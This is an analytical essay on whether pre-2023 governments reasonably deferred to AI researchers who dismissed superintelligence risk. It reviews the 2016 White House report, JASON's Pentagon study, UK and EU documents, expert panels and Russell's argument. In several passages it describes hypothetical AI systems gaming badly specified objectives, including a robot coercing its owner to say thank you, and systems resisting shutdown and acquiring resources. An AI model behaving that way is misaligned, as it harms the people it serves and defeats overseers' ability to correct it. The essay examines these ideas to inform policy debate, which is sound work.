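# Was It Reasonable for Governments to Defer to Skeptical AI Researchers Before 2023?

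## What governments said about superintelligence before 2023

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Some researchers and philosophers fear that people would lose control of such a system, and that the loss could be permanent or fatal for humanity. Their argument starts from an ordinary engineering problem. Developers usually specify what they want from an AI system indirectly, through a score or a set of examples, and a system can earn a high score in a way nobody intended. If the system is weak, its operators notice and switch it off. A system able to out-plan its operators might foresee the shutdown and prevent it, even without malice or consciousness, because a shutdown would end its pursuit of the goal.

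Most discussion of the risk treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, as a step toward superintelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine smarter than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, until human intelligence was left far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and around the same time the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk brought it to a much larger audience.

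Governments began discussing superintelligence in 2016, mostly in a few paragraphs of longer reports on AI. Officials in Washington and London tended to conclude that AGI was decades away, that harms from existing systems deserved attention first, and that superintelligence should not shape policy. They cited AI researchers as their authority for some of these conclusions. Many researchers, called "skeptical researchers" here, did believe that concern about catastrophic risk from superintelligence was unfounded, or that the risk was too remote to matter for policy. Officials deferred to these researchers if they adopted their judgment because of who held it, without assessing the argument themselves. The official documents vary considerably in how closely they fit that description.

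### The White House report of 2016

The most detailed treatment came from the Obama administration. In 2016 the White House science office held five public workshops on AI with universities and other bodies, and in June it invited written comments from the public. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in October. The Council's AI subcommittee had members from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and most of the large civilian departments. In the covering letter John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years.

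The National Science and Technology Council explained its reasoning for that estimate in about a page. It distinguished "Narrow AI", which handles specific jobs such as translation or image recognition, from "General AI" (AGI). It saw a "broad chasm" between the two and noted that decades of attempts to reach General AI by broadening narrow systems had made little progress. It then appealed to the authority of experts, citing the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that nobody would achieve General AI "for at least decades". The Council's technology committee agreed with that consensus.

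A footnote to that sentence suggests much less consensus. In it, the National Science and Technology Council reported that expert estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The year 2030 was then fourteen years off, well within the covering letter's 20-year period, and an expert who expected AGI by then did not agree that it was "at least decades" away. The two statements are compatible if few experts expected AGI that early, but the Council did not say how many held each view, and it cited no survey until fifteen pages later, in a passage on monitoring. It also did not explain why it should consult the private sector rather than the whole field.

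The rest of the footnote is about the history of excessive optimism. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early forecasts for machine translation were also too optimistic. The National Science and Technology Council concluded that it is "tempting but incorrect" to extrapolate from success at one task to general intelligence. These failures are a fair reason to distrust early dates, but they give less support to late ones, because a record of bad forecasts counts against forecasts in general. The Council noted elsewhere that technology forecasts beyond ten years had rarely been more accurate than a coin flip.

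The National Science and Technology Council's report next describes the fear of superintelligence accurately. The Council wrote that some people predict a sufficiently intelligent AI could build more intelligent successors, so that machines "quickly race far ahead of humans". In the dystopian version, humans would lose control of their destiny at best and go extinct at worst. In a footnote, the Council called such explosive growth far from certain and said gradual improvement past the human level was also plausible. It attributed the dystopian scenario to science fiction and recent statements by "influential industry leaders", and the happier picture, of AI systems as safe helpers and teammates, to "many researchers". A reader with no other source would have concluded that the worry came from outside the field.

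The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its own argument for this was that the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were sound. It conceded that "prudence dictates some attention" to the possibility that harmful superintelligence might someday arrive, but said such concerns should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI".

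Although the National Science and Technology Council thought concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, it still wanted research on longer-term capabilities and on ways to manage the challenges they might bring. It recommended that its own subcommittee watch for technical milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government track AI in other countries, and that industry tell the government when milestones seemed close. It also asked AI and safety professionals to build a mature discipline of AI safety engineering.

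The National Science and Technology Council had also listened to people who worked on the control of AI systems. Dario Amodei, first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", spoke at one of the workshops, and the report reproduces the paper's running example of a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The argument about superintelligence begins from the same difficulty. The Council discussed this difficulty in a chapter on fairness and safety, 25 pages after the discussion of General AI, and did not connect the two.

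### The Pentagon's scientific advisers

Three months later, in January 2017, a blunter judgment written for the Department of Defense became public. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked about AI from JASON, an independent group of elite scientists that studies technical questions for the US government. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* reported that the claimed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. In a passage quoted in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the report said the threats did not match the field's fastest-moving research directions but came from "dire predictions about one small area of research within AI", namely AGI. It cited Musk's warning as an example of public suspicion that is not always based on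 fact.

The JASON panel wrote that the Pentagon's AGI portfolio "should be modest" because AGI was not advancing rapidly. It considered systems that help people do their jobs a better investment. The Verge Today quoted one of its examples, a convoy of trucks in which only the first has a driver. The panel did not see the victories of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, as a breakthrough toward general cognition. It found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", a passage quoted in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*.

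A careful reader could have seen a gap in this inference at the time. JASON measured AGI by the number of researchers and the amount of funding under that name, and both were small. Those figures could help predict future machines only if general ability came from people who called their work AGI research, and it could instead come from mainstream work on neural networks. The panel knew that this mainstream work was advancing quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organization that publicized the study, JASON described the field as "jolted" since 2010 by the "broad and unforeseen successes" of neural networks. It also warned that these networks are "almost unknowably intricate" and fail in ways for which people have very little intuition.

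The JASON study is limited evidence of official thinking. As Motherboard noted, the panel's briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics, so it had a limited view of work inside companies and no view of classified military programs. JASON also has no role beyond giving advice. Steven Aftergood, who first reported on the study, described its work as influential but "purely advisory", and a Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that the department reads such reports alongside its own internal assessments.

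### Parliament, Congress and Brussels

Britain's House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence discussed the prospect of superintelligent machines, but wrote in *AI in the UK* (2018) that it believed the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The risks it had in mind were prejudice in automated decisions, concentration of data in large companies, disruption of jobs and malicious use. The report's summary described many current hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality". The committee had held an inquiry of about nine months, which included a visit to DeepMind, the London laboratory behind AlphaGo. It thought AI-specific regulation was inappropriate at that stage, but called for a global summit to agree norms for the technology.

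The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence presents the "mundane" verdict in its summary as its own belief, without appealing to a consensus of researchers. Two pages after the verdict, a footnote on fraudulent emails cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report whose contributors included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These were the two British academic centers best known for taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The committee knew of both centers and, in that footnote, used their work on a more immediate problem.

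The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, the same month as the White House report. The committee focused on skills, bias, transparency, accountability and privacy, not superintelligence. It judged sector-wide regulation premature but wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. It also proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for data science.

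Two US House subcommittees held a hearing in June 2018 that explicitly addressed AGI. According to the charter in the hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), the purpose was to discuss the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and research toward general intelligence. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the session, told members that "we are decades away" from AGI, without citing anyone. She then raised Musk's warning and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines. She said scientists were discussing such questions, "as farfetched as that sounds", but her constituents cared more about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on the research subcommittee, expected Congress to face the questions about humans and intelligent robots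 that science fiction had raised, and said "we need to be ready". The witnesses included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, a laboratory whose declared aim was to build AGI.

Of these bodies, the European Commission's expert group on AI came closest to recording the disagreement itself. Its draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 included a passage on long-term concerns, such as AI that improves itself without supervision, and the group acknowledged that its members disagreed sharply about including it. In the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019), the group shortened the passage and removed AGI and superintelligence from the main text. It still advised keeping long-term concerns in mind as possible "black swans", meaning rare events with major consequences. A footnote recorded that some people counted AGI and superintelligence among those concerns and that many others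 thought them unrealistic.

Official opinion varied and was changing in 2021. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, devoted most of its final report that March to defense and competition with China. It also briefly recommended that the government monitor progress toward more general AI and whether such systems stay aligned with human goals and values. In its National AI Strategy that September, the British government wrote that it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously.

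### Advice that pointed the other way

Officials also heard from people who thought the long-term risk deserved more attention. The White House's 2016 call for comments drew 161 responses, which the administration published on September 6, five weeks before the report. One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that studies how to keep highly capable AI under human control, and it urged attention to that research problem. The National Science and Technology Council drew on many of the submissions to discuss diversity in the AI workforce and cited DeepMind and Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons, but it cited none of the submissions in its pages on superintelligence.

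Dissent also came from inside the intelligence community. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard's Belfer Center wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published in July 2017, for Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for US intelligence, and had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. They argued that AI could transform national security as deeply as nuclear weapons, aircraft or computers had. They proposed reducing catastrophic risk as one of the goals of policy, and wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up organizations dedicated to AI safety. Their case was mainly about systems much nearer than superintelligence, so it counts more against complacency about AI in general than against the view that AGI was decades away.

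Matheny was also involved in the 2016 process. The federal plan for AI research that accompanied the White House report came from NITRD, the program that coordinates government research on computing, and it lists him as a co-chair of NITRD's task force on AI. The administration therefore had people within reach who could have argued against the official judgment.

The dissenters agreed with the skeptics more than the headlines of the time suggested. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce large-scale risks from technology, told Motherboard that he agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He and his allies disagreed with the skeptics chiefly about whether a danger that might be decades away called for work now.

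### Where officials deferred

The 2016 White House report is the clearest case of deference under the strict definition, but only on timing. The Council took a date from an expert community, named that community as its authority, and added little beyond a history of failed predictions. It did its own reasoning on policy, so a critic of its "little impact" conclusion has to answer that reasoning rather than just object that officials believed the wrong experts.

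Whether the Pentagon deferred is less clear. JASON, whose members were themselves scientists acting as advisers, reported what it believed most computer scientists thought. Officials would have deferred if they had kept AGI research small because JASON told them to, but the department's public comment doesn't show whether they did. The Lords reported their own belief after holding their own inquiry. Comstock repeated a common opinion without citing a source, but still took up the worry. The European group recorded a split among experts, which is close to the opposite of deferring to one side.

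The Commons report and most of the National Security Commission's report largely leave out superintelligence. This does not by itself show deference, since a committee may omit a topic because it trusts people who dismiss it or because its members were asking about something else. The charge that governments deferred to skeptical AI researchers therefore fits Washington in 2016 much better than London or Brussels. The fair criticism of the bodies that left superintelligence out is that they did not examine it.

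### Belief, action and inquiry

Judging these officials involves three separate questions. The first is how likely they should have thought it, given the evidence they had, that machines more capable than people would arrive within a given time and escape control. The second is what they should have done given that belief. The third is whether they tried hard enough to find out. Even if Holdren and Smith were right that AGI within 20 years was very unlikely, the administration could still have done too little about it, because unlikely disasters can be worth preparing for, as people do when they insure against fire. Officials could also have been wrong about the likelihood and still chosen sensible policies. They made a real effort to find out, holding five workshops and an open call for comments. But they claimed a consensus without citing a survey, and their account of the worry named no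 researcher who held it, which suggests that they put less effort into this topic.

The standard for all three is whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence available when it was made. The cut-off is the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before governments began to treat loss of control over AI as a regular policy issue, but each document is judged by what was known when it was published. The Council in October 2016 knew of AlphaGo but could not have known of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. The National Security Commission, reporting in March 2021, could have known of GPT-3, so it would have had to do more than the Council to defend the same statement that AGI was distant.

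## The case that trusting the skeptics was reasonable

Officials with no training in machine learning had to rely on advisers to judge the risk of superintelligence, and there is a serious case that they chose those advisers sensibly. The people who built AI systems thought general intelligence was a long way off. Senior researchers had met twice to consider the future of the field and had not been alarmed. Predictions of human-level machines had been failing for sixty years, no existing system behaved as the warnings described, and AI was already doing more ordinary kinds of harm.

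### The builders and their machines

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, was one of the most persistent skeptics. His October 2017 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", described seven mistakes that lead people to expect too much of AI. One is to confuse performance with competence, which the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still considers among the most relevant. A person who translates a contract well can usually also explain it and notice a missing clause, so observers assume the same of software that may only be able to translate it. Brooks wrote that such mistakes make people fear things that are "not going to happen" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make*, 2017). His examples included an AI with values unlike ours that might try to destroy us.

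In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) traced overconfidence about AI to four fallacies. People treat success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to seeing a monkey's climb up a tree as progress toward a moon landing. They assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for machines, although a program mastered Go long before any could play charades. They take words such as "reading" and "understanding" too literally when describing machines. Programs had outscored people on tests named for these skills, but on many of the tests a program could use statistical shortcuts to find the right answers without learning the skill. Finally, people think of intelligence as pure computation that needs no body, emotions or social life.

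Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

Officials had good reason to believe these researchers about the limits of AI systems at the time. It was harder to know how long those limits would last, and Mitchell did not claim to. She wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether bigger networks and more data could produce real understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. She was also arguing against many of her colleagues. She cited surveys in which the typical researcher expected human-level AI around the middle of the century, and she thought experts were still committing the fallacies she described. One of her examples was Ng, who had claimed in 2016 that AI could soon automate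 almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Officials could therefore cite Mitchell for one side of a dispute among researchers, but not as evidence of a consensus.

Brooks's essay has a different weakness. It begins with a saying by the futurist Roy Amara, which Brooks discussed in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018): people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in a few years, but it also suggests that people worry too little about superintelligence several decades away.

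Ng's Mars comparison works only if nobody is trying to build general AI, and by the end of 2015 both DeepMind and OpenAI were. That year, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected statements of concern from prominent researchers in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, including one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. He may have been badly wrong about the date, but he was building AI as much as Ng was.

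### What the field's own panels examined

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later polled researchers about superintelligence. After months of discussion by email and phone, the participants met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference center where biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

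One of the AAAI panel's three subgroups, "Pace, Concerns, Control", considered long-run danger and reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good had described. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panelists still wanted more research on verifying the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. The panelists also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

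Horvitz and Selman's report was the best expert finding against the danger that an official could have found, but it was thin. They gave no vote and no probability. They proposed that scientists share "the rationale for the overall comfort" they felt, but did not set that rationale out. They came closest when they contrasted AI researchers, who often found their field's pace disappointing, with the biologists of 1975, who had faced a sudden advance. That contrast was fair in 2009 but out of date by 2016, after neural networks had transformed the field. The co-chairs called their report interim, and Springer reprinted it in 2012 as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

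Not everyone on the panel shared this comfort, either. According to Alexander, the Chicago computer scientist David McAllester chaired the discussion of long-term control. He thought machines would inevitably learn to design smarter successors and called the prospect "incredibly dangerous".

The AAAI panel led Horvitz to found a permanent project at Stanford, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. In the founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the topics to investigate. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. A standing committee gave the project's first panel a much narrower assignment, which was to describe how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel itself limited the study to eight areas, such as transportation,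 health care and entertainment. Military uses were outside its scope.

Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the seventeen-member panel, which included Brooks, Etzioni and several scholars of law, economics and policy. Five of its members and four of the seven people on the standing committee had also sat on the AAAI panel. An official should therefore not have treated the two panels' opinions as independent.

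*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report by a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, gave as its main finding on danger that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel reasoned that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading voice on the danger of superintelligence, agreed with that finding in a press article reposted by the site gotcha!. But the panel also wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible", a much larger claim that its assignment did not call on it to examine. Tegmark said in the same article that this claim was controversial and that some AI researchers thought it too pessimistic about what AI could achieve.

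In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Barbara Grosz, who chaired the standing committee, and Stone wrote that the panelists drafted their sections in a single day-long session and revised them over the following months. The panelists deliberately gave little weight to views they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. This was a sensible way to write about delivery robots and tutoring software, but the panel's decision to set those views aside at the start was not evidence against them.

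Grosz and Stone credited their panel's report with helping to shape the White House's workshops and reports on AI. The report appeared six weeks before the National Science and Technology Council's own report. Officials could reasonably conclude from it that superintelligence was not imminent, but headlines such as Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* made it easy to come away with a more general reassurance.

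### Sixty years of failed forecasts

Herbert Simon's 1957 chess prediction, which the Council cited, was one of many like it. Mitchell quotes another prediction by Simon, from 1960, that machines would do any human work within twenty years. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within fifteen years. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Governments cut funding sharply in the 1970s after two official reviews, one British and one American, found the field's prospects poor. Enthusiasm collapsed again in the late 1980s, when programs built from human experts' rules kept failing in situations the rules did not cover.

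Brooks used this record in a 2014 blog post, early enough for the Council to have read it. He relied on Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing and told his readers to relax, because the field would be "spectacularly lucky" to have an AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

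Sotala objected to this use of his work in a comment quoted in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Brooks. He thought the study showed that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that nobody should be confident either way. Sotala was right about his own evidence. If forecasters say "twenty years" in every decade, their forecasts carry almost no information about the true date, and ignoring them does not make a late date more likely. Simon's chess prediction is a smaller example, since it was far too early but a computer did eventually win. People who confidently called a technology distant or impossible also have a poor record. Russell's favorite example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of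 the nuclear chain reaction.

Sixty years without AGI are still some evidence that it is hard to build. How much depends on what one believed at the outset. Suppose someone in 1956, when the field began, gave AGI a 1 in *v* chance of arriving in the first year, and then lowered that chance after each failure by a generalized form of Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the probability of something that has not yet happened. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

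*m* / (*n* + *m* + *v* − 1).

For 2016, *n* is 60, and the covering letter to the Council's report looked 20 years ahead. A starting chance of 1 in 2 gives a chance of about 25 percent over those 20 years, while a starting chance of 1 in 300 gives about 5 percent. Holdren and Smith's phrase "very unlikely" fits the lower figure much better, but an official could not tell from the list of failed predictions which starting chance to use. Skeptics had to justify the lower one by showing that the problem was hard, as Brooks and Mitchell tried to do.

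The record also weakened the worriers' case less than Brooks supposed. He thought they relied on early arrival dates for AI, but Bostrom thought that surveyed experts gave too little probability to late ones. In its reply, MIRI compared the situation to human flight. A well-informed person in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that flying machines would arrive within sixty years, but had no grounds for confidence that they were centuries away.

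### A danger with no example

In 2016 nobody could point to an AI system that had out-planned its operators and escaped their control, so skeptics thought the warnings were closer to speculation than to science. Brooks included "imagining magic" among his seven errors. He argued that if a future machine is different enough from anything people understand, they cannot know its limits, and nobody can prove a claim about it false. Inverse, a science news site, gave the example of the printer Johannes Gutenberg with a Kindle. Knowing nothing about batteries, he might assume that it would display its pages forever. Brooks held his own forecasts to a stricter standard by attaching dates to them in *My Dated Predictions* (2018).

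The complaint was fair when applied to talk of godlike machines, but Russell's argument was more specific. He began with the difficulty of writing down everything people value. If a designer's objective includes only some of the variables that determine a plan's outcome, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values, because sacrificing them doesn't lower its score. For example, a routing program designed only to minimize travel time will choose the fastest route regardless of how much fuel it uses. Engineers could test this part of the argument on existing programs. Russell then added the familiar worry that a sufficiently capable system would resist being shut down, and argued that it would also try to acquire resources, since they help with almost any task. Those were predictions about systems nobody had built, and in 2016 a skeptic could reasonably call them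 unproven.

Brooks, however, mostly answered a different argument. He thought a machine would have to be "volitional" and intentionally hostile to be dangerous, and that nobody knew how to build such a machine. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book, argued that a computer has no consciousness and so cannot have a real motive to kill anyone. Neither objection applies to the routing program, which wastes fuel without having any intentions or motives.

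Mitchell's objection was better. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent without the common sense to see that people did not want the Earth turned into paperclips, as in Bostrom's best-known example. A defender of Russell can answer that the machine might understand what people wanted and still pursue the objective it had. Mitchell would reply that psychology does not support the idea of a pure intellect whose goals are separate from emotion and culture. But her evidence came from humans, and the dispute was about whether machines must resemble them in this respect. She concluded only that it was "not at all clear" that these attributes could be separated, which is too cautious a conclusion to offer much reassurance.

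Skeptics' own claims were not always testable either. The claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible is no easier to test than the claim that they would be dangerous. Some members of the AAAI panel responded more usefully to the vagueness by asking for research that would define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to study.

### Whether one risk crowded out the other

Skeptics also argued, without relying on any forecast, that officials have limited time and AI was already affecting people. Grosz and Stone pointed to predictive policing, where flawed tools could lead the police to target innocent people. The Council wrote about unfair automated decisions in criminal justice and other areas, and about the legal and ethical problems of weapons without direct human control. Surveillance was also a growing concern, and Horvitz asked in his memo how to protect people from machines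 that infer their health, location and beliefs from data.

Misplaced fear could also do harm. Horvitz thought that people were already dying because health care was slow to adopt AI, and that the harm from such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about AI. Stone's panel warned that a fearful society might slow the technology or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe. If attention to superintelligence had led to broad restrictions, these harms could have been large.

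But few of the people worried about AI wanted broad restrictions. Alexander noticed that skeptics in the press kept arguing that human-level AI was far off and that banning AI research would be foolish. He agreed with both points, and wrote that the leaders of the movement did too. They mainly wanted research on keeping advanced systems under control, which would have taken little from the budget for studying discrimination or surveillance.

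The documents of the period show little sign that discussing distant AI risks took attention away from nearer ones. The Council wrote about a page on superintelligence and still wrote chapters on fairness and weapons in the same report. AAAI's panel had separate subgroups for long-term concerns, short-term challenges, and ethics and law. Horvitz put loss of control on the same list as privacy, warfare and threats to democracy. The Stanford study's narrow assignment excluded both loss of control and military AI, so leaving out the distant risk did not guarantee attention to the nearer ones.

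Displacement is more plausible where space is short, as in newspapers and congressional hearings. Musk's warnings attracted coverage that biased software rarely did, and a member of Congress with five minutes for questions has to choose what to ask about. This supports giving superintelligence a small share of official attention, but not ignoring it. Horvitz and Stone, who led the earlier panels, have since rejected the choice between short-term and long-term concerns. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which Stone co-wrote, described the short-term and long-term implications as both "of critical importance". The paper came after the period in question, but Horvitz's memo had already treated the two together in 2014.

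### What the position must assume

An official in 2016 had good expert support for believing that AGI would not arrive within a few years, and even Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat. But that belief alone does not justify setting superintelligence aside on the skeptics' word.

The case depends on the skeptics having spoken for most of their field, or at least for the part of it best placed to judge. Brooks, Ng and two overlapping panels do not establish this, especially since Mitchell described herself as correcting her colleagues. The case also depends on the skeptics' knowledge of current systems having been a good guide to systems several decades away. This was easier to assume in 2009, when researchers found progress disappointing, than in 2016, and it was harder still by 2021, when researchers openly disagreed about how far larger networks could go.

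The defender must also assume that preparation could wait. Ng's comparison depends on this assumption, since a future settlement on Mars would have plenty of time to deal with crowding. MIRI disputed it in a reply to Brooks, arguing that a 200-year wait for AGI would be no comfort if safe AGI took 250 years to develop. Neither the AAAI panel's interim report nor Stone's panel estimated how long the safety work would take. The Council's plan to watch for technical milestones was a partial answer, but it would work only if the milestones came early enough to leave time for the research.

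## The case that visible disagreement called for planning

An official could doubt that AI would ever escape human control and still have good reason to plan for it. People who took this view thought governments could justify planning without deciding which researchers were right, because competent people disagreed and the worried ones were describing a loss from which humanity might never recover. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, compared a modest investment in research to home insurance. They argued that it made sense if the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future was "merely non-negligible". They added that few researchers would claim with great confidence that the chance was negligible.

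Some of the field's founders were unsure when human-level AI would arrive. David McAllester, a dissenter on the AAAI panel, wrote that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once told him that when people asked, he said between five and five hundred years from now. Given that range, McAllester thought it prudent to consider how to make such machines friendly. Scott Alexander reprinted McAllester's remarks on Slate Star Codex in 2015.

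A householder buying insurance already knows that fire destroys houses, but officials had to judge both how likely highly capable AI was to arrive and how likely it was to do harm if it did. The "non-negligible" chance concerned only its arrival. The case for expecting harm depended on Russell's argument that such systems would be dangerous.

### Russell's argument

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. Russell and his co-authors gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, the best way to follow that instruction is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof would have caught the error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check a specification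 against.

Greater capability makes the original mistake worse. The vacuum cleaner wastes electricity until its owner notices. A more capable system can find more ways to satisfy a badly written objective, including ways its designer never imagined. Alexander's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a robot that is rewarded when it hears its owner say thank you. A weak robot may have to do the chores to earn this, while a strong one could hold the owner at gunpoint until he had said it a million times. Engineers usually find such errors by running a system, and then fix them. But a system that plans ahead has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, because both help it complete its task. It also gets better at preventing correction as it becomes more capable.

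Russell thought the problem was solvable. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behavior as evidence about it. Such a machine would let its owner switch it off, because the owner's attempt to do so suggests that it is doing something wrong. But he acknowledged that nobody had a working example that could handle preferences as complicated as real ones.

The step about self-preservation and resources is the weakest. It applies to systems that plan toward a goal, and nobody could know in 2016 that the most capable systems would plan this way. Russell and his co-authors stated the step conditionally and asked for research on when gathering resources would be a system's best strategy. An official who read them would have found a plausible mechanism and an important open question. That was a more serious case than the dystopian scenario the National Science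 and Technology Council attributed to science fiction and industry leaders.

The worry was also much older than Musk's warnings. Wilks (2019), a skeptic who thinks science fiction helped revive the idea of superintelligence, traces it to a 1951 warning by Alan Turing. Turing wrote that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective in 1960, and I. J. Good added runaway self-improvement in 1965. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe named all three men in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and wrote that, as far as they knew, none of them had ever called superintelligence imminent.

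### What researchers endorsed

Russell was the most prominent dissenter inside AI, but not the only one. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), saw "certainly a significant chance" of human-level AI within his audience's lifetimes and did not expect people to control it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading neural network researcher, called Russell's concerns reasonable. Both statements had appeared on Slate Star Codex more than a year before the White House report.

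Many more researchers signed an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which was accompanied by Russell's article of the same name. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that over 70 people had signed by January 11. The signatories came to include DeepMind's three founders, the president of AAAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks lay behind much of the field's recent progress.

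The signatories endorsed much less than some news outlets reported. The letter recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and calls this research important and timely. It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. The article accompanying the letter did discuss superintelligence, but as one research topic among many. Yet Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, reported on CNET that the signatories were pledging to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control.

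Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel and contributed to both documents, tried to correct the impression. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", though he thought a few people should work on defining the problem. The magazine said researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were in the "extreme minority", but it gave no count. The letter eventually drew more than 8,000 signatures, but some came from people outside the field, such as the geneticist George Church, so the total doesn't show how common that concern was among researchers.

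The skeptics' signatures may be the most useful ones for planning. LeCun signed the letter, and so did Oren Etzioni, who sat on both of the expert panels that skeptics could cite. Etzioni had publicly asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, so an official could not use his doubts about superintelligence as a reason against research on keeping AI under control. The letter also did not show that most of the field feared extinction.

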